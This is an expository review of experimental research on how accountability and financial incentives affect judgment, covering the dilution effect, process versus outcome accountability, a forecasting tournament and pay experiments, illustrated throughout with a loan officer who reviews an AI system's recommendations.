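Tetlock and Boettger also describe the effect in terms of resemblance. People may predict Robert's grades by asking how much he resembles their idea of a poor student. Studying three hours a week fits that idea closely. Playing tennis and being cheerful have no bearing on his grades, but they aren't part of that idea, so each detail makes him seem less typical. He therefore seems less typical the more thoroughly someone combines all the details.

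Extra effort therefore made people use more information without making them better at telling which information was useful. In Camerer and Hogarth's terms, people supplied more labor but had no more of the capital needed to direct it. A loan officer who knows she will have to discuss an application might find meaning in the applicant's hobbies or the tone of a cover letter, and so give less weight to a missed payment.

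The experiment doesn't prove that complex thinking caused the larger dilution effect. Among people who received irrelevant facts about Robert, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction was −0.36. It weakened to −0.21 once the researchers controlled for complexity, so complexity explains at most part of the relationship. Each number in the table is also based on only 20 people, though the two scenarios gave similar results.

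Whether the participants made a mistake is also debatable. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so a participant could reasonably assume that the researchers had a reason for mentioning tennis. Tetlock and Boettger raise this objection themselves. The instructions did say that the information might not be useful, but accountable participants expected an interview about the types of information people use, which may have encouraged them to find a use for everything. Since Robert was fictional, there were no real grades to check the predictions against.

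The dilution effect is harder to excuse in experiments with marbles or balls drawn from containers, where probability theory gives a correct answer. Those experiments show that the effect can be a real error, but not that accountability makes it worse. The objection may not matter much in a bank, because loan files contain plenty of material that nobody selected for its relevance. An officer who assumes that all of it means something will make worse decisions, even if that assumption would be reasonable in conversation.

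Accountability can also make it harder for people to abandon a failing policy or to compromise. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board of directors, because abandoning the policy would have meant admitting a mistake. This looks like defensive bolstering, with money at stake as well as opinions. Negotiators who must justify a deal to the group they represent find it harder to compromise, probably because a concession would make them look weak.

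Tetlock and Mellers list further experiments in which accountable people became more averse to risk or ambiguity, or accepted reasoning that was plausible but wrong. Hall and colleagues also report that accountability can increase age stereotyping and lead to flawed performance evaluations. Some of these responses may be sensible for the person making them, as when a loan officer becomes stricter because she will have to answer for every default.

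### The conditions under which accountability helps

By the late 1990s, then, researchers had found that accountability could reduce biases, increase them or leave them alone. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and asked when each result occurs. They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking when people learn of it before they form an opinion, and when they expect an audience that

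- has views they do not know;
- is interested in accuracy;
- is interested in how they reached the judgment, rather than in a particular outcome;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

The experiments already described support the first condition and the advance warning most directly. The reasons for three of the other conditions are fairly intuitive. If the audience cares about something other than accuracy, such as loyalty or speed, people will direct their effort there. If the audience knows little about the subject, a weak justification may satisfy it. If people think the audience has no right to ask, they may comply as little as possible. Experiments that compare accountability for process with accountability for outcomes test the remaining condition.

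Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a better judgment. Tetlock and Boettger's participants heard about the interview before they saw any evidence, and their instructions did not include the interviewer's opinion of Robert. They thought in more complex ways, as Lerner and Tetlock's conclusion would predict, but they made worse use of the evidence. The conditions are better understood as a guide to when accountability will make people think harder and more critically, and whether that improves the judgment depends on the task.

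A bank could meet some of these conditions fairly easily by announcing in advance that it will review a random sample of decisions, and by choosing reviewers who understand lending. Keeping the reviewers' views unknown is harder, as *Do the Right Thing* illustrates.

### From students to professionals

Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied staff at several advertising agencies who already had a good idea of what their superiors liked. Some worked in research or account service (dealing with clients), and others worked in the creative department. Researchers and account staff tend to answer to supervisors who favour quantitative analysis, while creative staff answer to people who value empathy and personal judgment.

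The experiment simulated a meeting about advertisements. Participants first gave their private opinions of 12 ads. They then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each ad. Brown varied how informative the research was and whether participants expected to be held accountable for their predictions. A statistical model estimated how much weight each person gave to the two sources, which in simplified form looks like this:

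prediction = a + (b × own opinion) + (c × research result)

The constant a reflects a general tendency to predict high or low, b is the weight on the person's own opinion, and c is the weight on the research. Brown could then compare these weights across departments and conditions.

Accountability made research and account staff give more weight to the research, and it made creative staff give it less. Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher and a creative both give an ad 8 out of 10, but it scores 4 in the research. If both weight their own opinion and the research equally, they both predict 6. If accountability leads the researcher to put three-quarters of the weight on the research and the creative to put three-quarters on personal opinion, they predict 5 and 7. Each prediction is now easier to defend to the people who matter in that person's department, but the two colleagues disagree.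 Brown concluded that accountability can make it harder for a mixed group to reach a consensus.

The acceptability heuristic therefore seems to apply to methods as well as to opinions. Participants only needed to know what kind of argument the supervisor would accept, not whether the supervisor would like a particular ad. A loan officer could be in a similar position if her department admires statistical models or prides itself on knowing its customers personally.

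In a more favourable result, Brown found that accountable participants relied more heavily on their own judgment when the research was not very informative. The students who read about Robert's tennis had done nearly the opposite and used irrelevant information. Professionals may be better at recognising poor evidence in their own field, or having their own opinion to fall back on may have helped. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

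Accountability also made the advertising staff in Brown's study more confident, whether or not their predictions were accurate. In contrast, Tetlock and Kim found that it made confidence more realistic, and Tetlock and Boettger found that it lowered confidence. Brown's participants may have felt reassured because they could use a style of reasoning that their colleagues would approve of. For an employer, a confident and well-argued justification is therefore weak evidence that a decision was right.

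Brown's study was unusual in using professionals. Aleksovska and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decision-making and behaviour, but cautioned that the findings do not always transfer to public administration, the field they were writing for. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022), which draws on their review, reports that 83% of the research was done in laboratories and 73% with students, and that the effects are consistently larger for students than for professionals. Researchers have most often found that accountable people take longer to decide, which is evidence of effort but not of better judgment.

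The review covers a wide range of work, but it can't correct for unpublished results, such as experiments that found no effect. Aleksovska and colleagues searched five databases for the words "accountability" and "experiment", and screened 6,559 records after removing duplicates. The early literature on accountability in organisations also came from few people. Hall and colleagues cite a 1998 search of management and psychology journals that found fewer than 50 references to accountability, about half of them by five researchers and their colleagues.

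*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* also reports three new experiments modelled on Tetlock's murder trial, with a more realistic case and mostly professional participants. In the case, a semi-public organisation in Germany had gone bankrupt, and participants judged how likely its chief executive was to be guilty of mismanagement. They read 18 pieces of evidence, nine on each side, and could not take notes or look back. The first experiment used 86 students and the second 77 professional regulators. Some participants in each received written notice that someone would assess their judgments.

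The notice had no effect in either group. Discussions afterwards showed that some participants had missed or disregarded it. The two experiments showed a strong recency effect, in which people who read the incriminating evidence last judged the chief executive more harshly. Tetlock's students had favoured the first evidence, but they had had two minutes to think before recalling it, while these participants answered immediately. The regulators were as susceptible to the recency effect as the students in these experiments, if not slightly more so, but the students made twice as many errors in recalling the evidence. Only 8% of the students made no errors, compared with almost half of the regulators.

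In the third experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, the accountable participants expected to explain themselves face to face to their peers and professors. This time, they recalled more of the evidence correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer errors (p = 0.027) than the other participants. The article also reports that they took longer to decide and showed no recency bias. Their style of reasoning did not change. The measure of style was cruder than Tetlock's, since it mainly separated people who listed arguments in bullet points from those who connected them, but the result does not support his finding that accountability makes reasoning more complex.

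The third experiment is encouraging because it used professionals and a task close to their work. However, it is not a clean replication, because the researchers added it after the first two had shown no effect of accountability and changed the participants, the scenario and the form of accountability at once. The samples were also modest, and their size was not based on a power calculation. The weak written notice may explain why the first two experiments found no effect. Participants' comments suggest this, and it is plausible because people who haven't noticed that they will be questioned have no reason to prepare. But the other changes could also explain the different result. A scheduled conversation with a colleague is much harder to overlook than a line about audits in a bank's staff manual, which might have as little effect as the written notice did.

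## Answering for method or for results: experiments and a ten-month forecasting tournament

A reviewer can ask a loan officer how she reached her decisions or how they turned out. Lerner and Tetlock expected the question about method to produce more careful thinking, and most early experiments that compared the two supported that expectation. In a later ten-month forecasting tournament, people who answered for results became more accurate.

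### The early case for process accountability

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) ran one of the first direct comparisons. Participants judged other people's attitudes and gave probabilities for their answers. Some expected to justify their method, and others expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy.

The result showed only limited benefits from process accountability, though later writers often cite it as a win. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that overall accuracy did not improve. Process accountability improved calibration in one experiment, meaning that things people called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. In another, it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to true things than to false ones. People who had to justify their method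 also used irrelevant information more often, much like the students who read about Robert's tennis.

Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) found a clearer benefit. In their experiment, as described in de Langhe's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Contingencies*, participants judged managers' leadership potential from an interview. Those accountable for their method judged more accurately than those accountable for results. They were also more attentive (they took more notes, for example), and their attentiveness statistically accounted for the gain in accuracy.

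Researchers have offered several explanations. People control how they work but not how things turn out, so outcome accountability may cause stress, which may narrow their attention. People held accountable for outcomes are also told to get a good result without being told how. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared this to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Sluga doubts both explanations in *Hour of Judgment*, another doctoral thesis. Sluga found only one experiment that measured stress, by Häusser and colleagues, and stress levels were similar under the two kinds of accountability. Process accountability in the laboratory offers hardly any guidance either, because it is usually just a warning that someone will ask participants about their method.

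### Rules and remembered cases

Another possibility is that having to explain a method makes people think more analytically. If so, process accountability should help only on tasks that suit analysis. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested this in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, using a task in which people learned from experience.

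In their first study, 131 students predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. In each of 120 rounds, students saw a phone, predicted its popularity score and then learned the actual score. Half expected to be interviewed about their strategy, and the other half expected to be evaluated on their accuracy. The researchers used two scoring systems, shown here without the small random error they added.

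| Features the phone has | Score in the simple version | Score in the complex version |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 1 | 1 |
| Only the first | 4 | 7 |
| Only the second and third | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 7 | 1 |

In the simple version, each feature always adds the same number of points, so a student can work out a rule for each feature and add up the results. In the complex version, the second and third features together add six points to a phone that lacks the first feature but take six points away from one that has it. A rule for each separate feature is useless here, and remembering similar phones and how they scored works better.

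Students accountable for their process made smaller errors in the simple version, but the two groups did equally well in the complex version. The process group reported more systematic, effortful thinking in both versions, but this thinking was associated with better predictions only in the simple one. A loan officer who has to explain how she makes decisions may get better at applying rules such as "a missed payment counts against the applicant", but no better at noticing that an unusual application resembles one that went wrong three years ago.

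The advantage in the simple version may also be smaller than it first appeared. When Sluga repeated that part of the study with students from the same university, the difference was in the same direction but about half as large, and the statistical evidence for it was much weaker.

A comparison between two kinds of accountability also can't show whether one helps or the other hurts, so Hoffmann and colleagues compared process accountability with no accountability instruction. People learned to judge from pictures how poisonous various bugs were. On 20 of 250 rounds, chosen at random, some of them had to explain their judgment well enough for another person to reproduce it. This made no difference to accuracy, either on a task that favoured remembered cases (144 people) or on one that favoured rules (110 people), though people were slightly less confident in the judgments they had to explain.

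Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that outcome accountability may have worsened people's judgment in the earlier studies, rather than process accountability improving it. However, they paid all their participants for accurate judgments, so even their comparison group was answering for results to some extent.

### Ten months of forecasting

All of these experiments lasted a single session or slightly longer, and the rule that produced the right answers never changed. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied people who, from August 2014 to June 2015, forecast world events in a competition sponsored by IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the new year and whether a European Union country would report a case of Ebola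 by June. Forecasters could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers, nearly all of them graduates, to one of three kinds of accountability. They gave everyone the same 90-minute training in good forecasting habits, such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

- **Outcome:** Forecasters answered only for their accuracy. They received a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month.
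- **Process:** Forecasters received a monthly score out of 100 for how they worked. Half came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters, who rated how useful their written explanations were and how well they applied the training.
- **Hybrid:** Accuracy and process counted equally.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance, and so gives a 25% chance to its not happening. If it happens, the score is

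(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A 75% forecast scores 1.125 if the event doesn't happen. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The rule rewards honesty, because someone who believes in a 75% chance can expect an average score of 0.375 by saying so, but 0.5 by exaggerating to 100%.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average. The last column below shows the probability that a forecaster would have to put on the right answer to a two-option question to get the same score.

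| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 63% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 61% |
| Process | 0.330 | 59% |
| Outcome, recruited separately | 0.282 | 62% |
| No accountability, recruited separately | 0.411 | 55% |

The outcome group's error was 16% lower than the process group's. This gap was fairly small, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the spread of the scores) of 0.23. Cohen's d for the gap between the hybrid and process groups was 0.15.

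The largest gap (0.49) was between outcome accountability and no accountability, but this comparison is the least reliable. The abstract describes everyone as randomly assigned. According to the methods section, however, the people in this comparison joined separately, after reading press coverage, and the results section includes a caution that assignment to the no-accountability group was not random. That group also received no training and no feedback. The lack of training probably matters little, because another outcome-accountability group without training scored 0.269, about the same as the trained one. But people can hardly learn from results they never see, so the lack of feedback could matter a great deal.

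The differences were also smaller for individuals than for group averages. Process forecasters had only slightly worse individual Brier scores than outcome forecasters, and the overall difference on a second measure of accuracy was not statistically significant. Hybrid and outcome forecasters were about equally accurate.

Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help people at first, by steering them away from common mistakes, and to hold them back later, but only the second prediction was correct. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, so a one-hour experiment might have shown no difference. The outcome group was more accurate on later questions (p < 0.01). In the group averages, its lead also grew between the opening and closing of a typical question.

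Process accountability did make forecasters' written explanations more persuasive. Other forecasters, who were not competing with these groups, read the explanations and could then revise their own forecasts. They revised after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of revisions were improvements, and the average improvement was the same whichever group had written the explanation. The hybrid group got most of the gain in persuasiveness with little loss of accuracy.

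As a rough sign of engagement, 85–86% of participants in the outcome groups stayed through the ten-month tournament, compared with 78–82% in the process and hybrid groups. They were volunteers who enjoyed forecasting, so employees might react differently to being scored on results.

### Following the rules for show

Organisations that want good judgment often write down what a good process looks like. Patil and colleagues argue that this changes the effect of process accountability. Participants in most laboratory experiments did not know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the approved steps without much thought and, if the decision turns out badly, say that they followed procedure.

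If a bank required its officers to write three reasons for accepting each AI recommendation, an officer could soon start pasting in stock sentences. Her files would look well reasoned even though she was thinking no harder than before.

Demanding that people show their reasoning can also suggest that their manager considers them careless or incompetent. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which close monitoring that signalled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. They suspect that process accountability sent the opposite signal in the laboratory comparisons. Participants accountable for their process typically expected an interview, which suggests that someone is interested in what they think, whereas those accountable for outcomes often did not. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore have come from participants feeling respected.

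The tournament offers some support for the worry about empty compliance. Forecasters who reported using the recommended habits were more accurate, and this was equally true in all three groups. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use them, was the least accurate. Perhaps some of its members adopted the habits only superficially. However, Chang and colleagues had made this harder than it would be with many workplace checklists, because they did not reveal exactly which habits counted and they asked the raters to reward useful insights rather than recited guidelines.

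People judged by outcomes also have a reason to manipulate the measures. Patil and colleagues describe a study in which managers heard that teachers judged by their pupils' test results had found ways to adjust the scores. Liberal managers mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers by their methods, while conservative managers mostly blamed the teachers and wanted stricter judgment by results. When the managers heard a similar story about companies and minority hiring targets, the two groups swapped positions.

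### Why the findings differ, and what resembles daily work

Repeated feedback can't be the whole explanation, because de Langhe and colleagues' students received feedback 120 times and still did better on the simple version of the task when they were held accountable for their process. But their task never changed, so once a student had found the rule, careful thinking was enough to apply it. In the tournament, a method that worked for an election might fail for an epidemic, so forecasters had to keep learning which methods worked, and they had months to do it.

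The form of accountability also differed: the students expected an open-ended interview, while the forecasters received scores based partly on set guidelines. Outcome forecasters also got regular accuracy scores, which process forecasters did not see until the season ended. Although process forecasters learned how each question turned out, some of the outcome group's growing lead may have come from better feedback rather than from accountability for results.

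The tournament is closer to the loan officer's job in length and variety. She works with the same AI system for months or years, while the economy and the applicants change. Chang and colleagues add that process accountability may work best where standard procedures reliably produce good results, but that these jobs are also the easiest to hand over to an algorithm. If the bank can write down every step of a good lending decision, the AI system can probably carry out those steps already, and the officer is there to handle the applications that those steps don't fit.

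The loan officer gets much worse feedback than a forecaster, though. A loan can take years to default, and the bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Her results also depend heavily on the AI, since she can match its accuracy by accepting all its recommendations. A manager who wants to discuss a file while she still remembers it will usually have to ask about her method, because there is no result yet.

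## Experiments on pay, from nothing to a month's income

Experimenters have offered people from a few cents to more than a month's income for a single answer. In the 74 experiments that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, pay usually didn't change average performance. When it did, the change came mostly from going from no extra pay to a little. Multiplying the stakes by 2, 4 or 20 seldom brought a similar gain.

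### Where pay helped, did nothing or hurt

Pay helped most often with memory, clerical work and judgments that require tedious attention. In a 1969 experiment by Kahneman and Peavler, people learned pairs of digits and nouns, such as "3-frogs". A correct answer earned 1 cent for some pairs and 5 cents for others. People recalled 18% of the 1-cent nouns and 55% of the 5-cent nouns, and their pupils widened slightly more for the 5-cent nouns. Some of the gap in recall may have arisen because people neglected the 1-cent pairs, so paying 5 cents for every pair might have improved recall less.

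Pay can also help people tolerate boredom. In one type of experiment, people bet over and over on which of two lights will come on. If the red light comes on more often, the best policy is to bet on red every time, but most people vary their bets. In a 1964 experiment, people chose the more frequent light 70% of the time without pay, 77% with low pay and 93% with higher pay. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people vary their bets partly to amuse themselves, and do so less when it costs them money.

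Pay did little to improve performance when a task was very easy or very hard. In another pupil experiment, people heard four digits and repeated them, adding 0 or 1 to each. Higher pay widened their pupils, but they were already 88% accurate at the lower rate and did not improve. Real money also did not improve people's bids in a notoriously difficult problem about buying a company.

In a few experiments, pay made people less accurate. In the case mentioned earlier, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict from grades which students had won honours. A simple formula was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly used it and got 66% right, while those who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to abandon it and got 63% right. The difference is small, though, and Camerer and Hogarth expected many of the negative results to be controversial and urged researchers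 to repeat them.

Higher pay also often made answers less spread out, even when the average stayed the same, probably because fewer people answered carelessly. That alone might make higher pay worthwhile for a bank if a few careless loan approvals cause most of its losses.

Camerer and Hogarth described their review as informal. They included experiments they happened to know of and those in four leading economics journals, so their counts are only a rough guide. They also cite a more systematic 1998 review of 47 studies in applied psychology. Of these, 41 measured how much work people did, and most found that pay increased it. Only six measured the quality of the work, and the effects were weak.

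### Very small payments

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether a tiny payment is better than none. They gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to answer 50 questions from a university admissions test, most of which called for reasoning or computation. Everyone received 60 shekels (about $17) for coming. Three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer.

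| Pay per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.4 | 6 |
| 0.1 shekel (about 3 US cents) | 23.1 | 11 |
| 1 shekel (about 29 cents) | 34.7 | 0 |
| 3 shekels (about 86 cents) | 34.1 | 0 |

Students who earned 3 cents per correct answer did worse than students who earned nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that any mention of money makes people see the task as paid work and then judge whether the pay is worth the effort. Fifty correct answers at the lowest rate would have added only $1.43 to the $17 the students already had. Some students may have found the offer insulting.

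Much of the drop came from students who gave up. Eight students in the 3-cent group answered nothing correctly, compared with four in the unpaid group. When Gneezy and Rustichini left out everyone with fewer than 16 correct answers, the averages were 30.7 and 33.1, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Even with everyone included, the evidence that tiny payments are worse than none is modest (p = 0.09), while the evidence that 1 shekel is better than 0.1 is much stronger (p < 0.001).

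The same pattern appeared outside the classroom. Pairs of teenagers collecting for charity raised an average of 239 shekels when unpaid, 154 when they could keep 1% of the total and 219 when they could keep 10%.

A much larger experiment found no such dip. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, compared 18 ways of motivating people to do a short, simple online task. The sample was almost 10,000 people, or about 550 per group, according to Mapping Ignorance's summary, *What motivates effort?* (2018). A piece rate of a tenth of a cent raised output by 24% compared with no piece rate, one cent raised it by 33%, and ten cents added only another 7%. DellaVigna and Pope concluded that very low pay did not crowd out effort. However, people who do online tasks for money probably expect small sums and are less likely to feel insulted than students taking a test. A token bonus therefore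 seems risky only in some settings.

Most students did not foresee that a small payment could lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini told 53 other students that they would each earn 1 shekel for every correct answer a test-taker gave, and let them choose whether to give the test-taker 0.1 shekel of it. The test-taker would know the rate in advance. Of the 53 students, 46 chose to pay, which would have cut their earnings from 28.4 shekels to about 20.8 each, going by the averages in the table.

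Tripling the pay from 1 shekel to 3 made no difference, although few students were close to a perfect score. In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the data and argue that ability mattered more than pay. The median student got 24 questions right at 0.1 shekel and 37 at 1 shekel, a gap of 13. But among students paid 1 shekel, the gap between the top and bottom quarters was also 13 (41 against 28), and scores in the two best-paid groups ranged from 16 to 50. Rydval and Ortmann assume that students on the same pay tried about equally hard. Some probably didn't, so ability may explain less of the variation than Rydval and Ortmann suggest.

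### Which online tasks respond to a bonus

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) looked for a way to predict whether a bonus would improve someone's work. They hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and offered 50 cents for each of four tasks. Some workers could also earn a $1 bonus for good work.

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Did the bonus improve quality? |
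|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling errors in an article | Yes, by 0.42 errors per minute | Yes |
| Spotting differences between pairs of images | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute | Yes |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No clear effect |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | No |

The workers who transcribed handwriting were already 95% accurate without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. Those who transcribed speech were only 75% accurate, but a bonus did not help them either, whether they had to get 80%, 85% or 90% of the words right to earn it. Listening harder may not have helped them make out unclear words.

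Ho and colleagues recommend that employers run a small trial at a fixed rate and check whether people who spend longer on the task do better. A bank could do this with old loan files before paying any bonuses. The test isn't conclusive, because people who take longer may differ in other ways, such as being more conscientious. The match between the two columns is also only suggestive, because it is based on just four tasks.

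In the spelling task, a five-cent bonus had little effect, but each extra dollar led people to find 1.4 more errors on average, with smaller gains once the bonus was already large. This may explain why Yin, Chen and Sun, in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, found that the size of a bonus affected neither quality nor effort. According to Ho and colleagues, the smallest bonus in that experiment was 4 cents on a base payment of 1 cent, which may already have been enough to get people's full effort.

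Ho and colleagues also found that workers paid a flat fee still have something at stake, because they can lose their pay and damage their rating on the site if an employer rejects their work. When the researchers guaranteed the 50 cents to anyone who found a single error, people found 1.5 fewer errors. A guaranteed extra dollar improved proofreading about as much as a dollar that depended on quality, perhaps because people worked harder to avoid losing the larger sum, but it cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97. A salaried loan officer is in a similar position, since she may lose her job if her work is poor enough.

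### A month's income for one answer

A few dollars may be too little to make people think hard about a difficult problem. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford bonuses that were very large by local standards. The higher bonus was 13,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $130. The median participant earned 12,000 shillings a month and spent 10,000.

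Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. The researchers then announced a randomly assigned bonus of either $1.30 or $130 and asked two questions about a different bias. One of these two questions, chosen at random, counted for payment. Because the size of the bonus was random, the comparison between $1.30 and $130 is sound. The comparison with no bonus is weaker because the questions without a bonus always came first.

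The questions tested four well-known biases. Two of them came in an abstract and a more intuitive version, which made six tasks in all.

- **Intuitive reasoning.** The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
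- **Base-rate neglect.** People judge how likely something is from a piece of evidence and overlook how common it was to begin with.
- **Failures of contingent reasoning.** In the Wason selection task, participants see four cards showing 3, 8, green and brown, and a friend claims that every card with an even number is green on the other side. They have to pick the cards that could expose a lie. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one, which can't disprove the claim. The intuitive version has the same logic, but asks which customers in a bar to check for underage drinking.
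- **Anchoring.** An irrelevant number influences people's estimates. Here the students' phone numbers and birth years produced a number close to either 20 or 80. They said whether a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below that number, and then estimated it.

The table shows the results for the five tasks that the researchers scored as right or wrong.

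| Task | Extra time at $130 compared with $1.30 | Correct: no bonus | Correct: $1.30 | Correct: $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card selection, abstract | 30% | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card selection, intuitive | 28% | 53% | 59% | 62% |

The $1.30 bonus hardly changed how long students spent on a question. The $130 bonus increased it by 39% on average, or about 72 seconds, but error rates still ranged from roughly 40% to 90%. Anchoring was similar whatever the bonus, and students who saw a number near 80 gave estimates about 30 points higher than those who saw a number near 20.

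Only the Cognitive Reflection Test showed a statistically significant improvement between $1.30 and $130. The result was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so it would not remain significant after a strict correction for testing six tasks. The improvement is plausible, though, because people who pause can easily check the tempting answer. In the bat-and-ball question, if the ball costs 10 shillings, the bat costs 110 and the total is 120, which is too much.

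The results are most conclusive for the abstract tasks, where the researchers could rule out gains of more than 4 percentage points on the base-rate problems and 3 points on the card task. On the intuitive versions, they could rule out only gains of more than 18 and 14 points, respectively, so a very large bonus may help somewhat there.

### Why more time did not supply the method

One of the base-rate problems is about breast cancer screening. Of women screened at age 40, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women who have cancer and for 9.6% of women who don't. If a woman's mammogram is positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

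It helps to imagine 1,000 women:

1. Ten of them have cancer, and 8 of these test positive.
2. The other 990 don't have cancer, but about 95 of them test positive anyway.
3. So 103 women test positive, and 8 of them have cancer.

8 / (8 + 95) ≈ 7.8%

The students' answers were usually much too high. A common mistake is to answer 80%, which is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, rather than the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. A student who makes this mistake can spend several more minutes rereading the question without getting any closer, and might only feel more confident. To get the right answer, the student has to realise that false alarms come from a group 99 times as large as the group with cancer, and a larger bonus doesn't supply that insight. The answers of students who could earn $130 were no closer to the correct probability, on average, than those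 of students who could earn $1.30.

The intuitive version gave students the counts (8 of every 10 women with cancer, 95 of every 990 without) and a diagram. This raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 25% at the same $1.30 bonus, whereas increasing the bonus a hundredfold did not improve results on the abstract version. A loan officer has to make the same kind of calculation when a system flags an application as possible fraud. If fraud is rare, most flagged applicants may be honest, and showing her how many past alerts were false may help more than a bonus.

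Other evidence from the experiment suggests that people lacked a method rather than motivation. Among students with the same bonus, each extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of getting it right. Nobody used all the time available. Students also had little reason to keep thinking, whatever the bonus, because they were already quite confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 6.2 out of 7 on the card tasks, and the larger bonus barely changed it.

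Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict the results, with a $100 prize for the most accurate set of predictions. The forecasters, who knew how participants had done without a bonus, expected performance to improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one. They were right that the biases would not disappear, but more than half of their predictions fell outside the range consistent with the data, and 90% of those were too optimistic. In DellaVigna and Pope's survey of 208 experts, a sizeable share wrongly expected very low pay to reduce effort.

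In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review of experimental practice, Gneezy concludes that even very high pay does not eliminate biases. The review mentions one counterexample, a 2010 study by Charness and colleagues of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Participants with modest incentives made this error much less often than participants in the original experiments. Because these were separate experiments, something other than pay may explain part of the difference.

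### Markets, repetition and learning

The Nairobi results are strong evidence, at least for these biases, against many economists' long-held suspicion that biases found in the laboratory would disappear if people had enough money at stake. The game theorist Robert Aumann complained in 1990 about experiments on confused participants "paid off by pittances". A better reason to doubt that laboratory biases carry over to ordinary life is that people rarely face an important problem only once, with no feedback and nobody to ask.

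Camerer and Hogarth take this argument seriously. Because knowledge builds up slowly, a short experiment may understate the effect of pay in ordinary life, where people can take classes, seek advice or practise. Someone who could earn a month's income every time she solved a base-rate problem would presumably look up the method. Practice can also replace higher pay, as in the auctions described earlier. In some committee experiments, practice had about the same effect as a hundredfold increase in pay.

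Market experiments show that the effect of pay can depend on repetition. In a 1965 experiment by Vernon Smith, buyers and sellers traded over several periods. In one version only four of the 27 traders received money each period, and in the other everyone did. Paying everyone made almost no difference in the first period, when prices in both versions were more than $2 away from the level that economic theory predicted. By the fourth period, prices were 63 cents away when only four traders received money and 9 cents away when all of them did.

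Markets also give traders feedback and repeated attempts, which the Nairobi students did not have. A trader who asks too much fails to sell, sees what others are charging and can try again a few minutes later. She can arrive at a sensible price without understanding the theory behind it. What she learns may not help her with a different problem, as the bidders who failed to adjust to a larger auction showed.

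Experience and high stakes don't reliably remove biases in real work. Enke and colleagues cite field studies that found anchoring in art auctions and the gambler's fallacy (expecting a run of similar outcomes to reverse) among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. These studies did not compare high stakes with low ones, so the biases might have been worse if less had been at stake. But the people in them made the same kind of decision repeatedly as part of their jobs and still showed the biases.

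## When very large payments make people do worse

Offering the Nairobi students a month's income did little to improve their reasoning, but it didn't clearly harm it either. In an experiment in rural India with stakes of similar size, the people offered the most money did much worse than everyone else, and they appear to have choked. Psychologists usually judge choking against a person's own ability, so a weak chess player who loses an important game hasn't necessarily choked.

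### Six games in an Indian town

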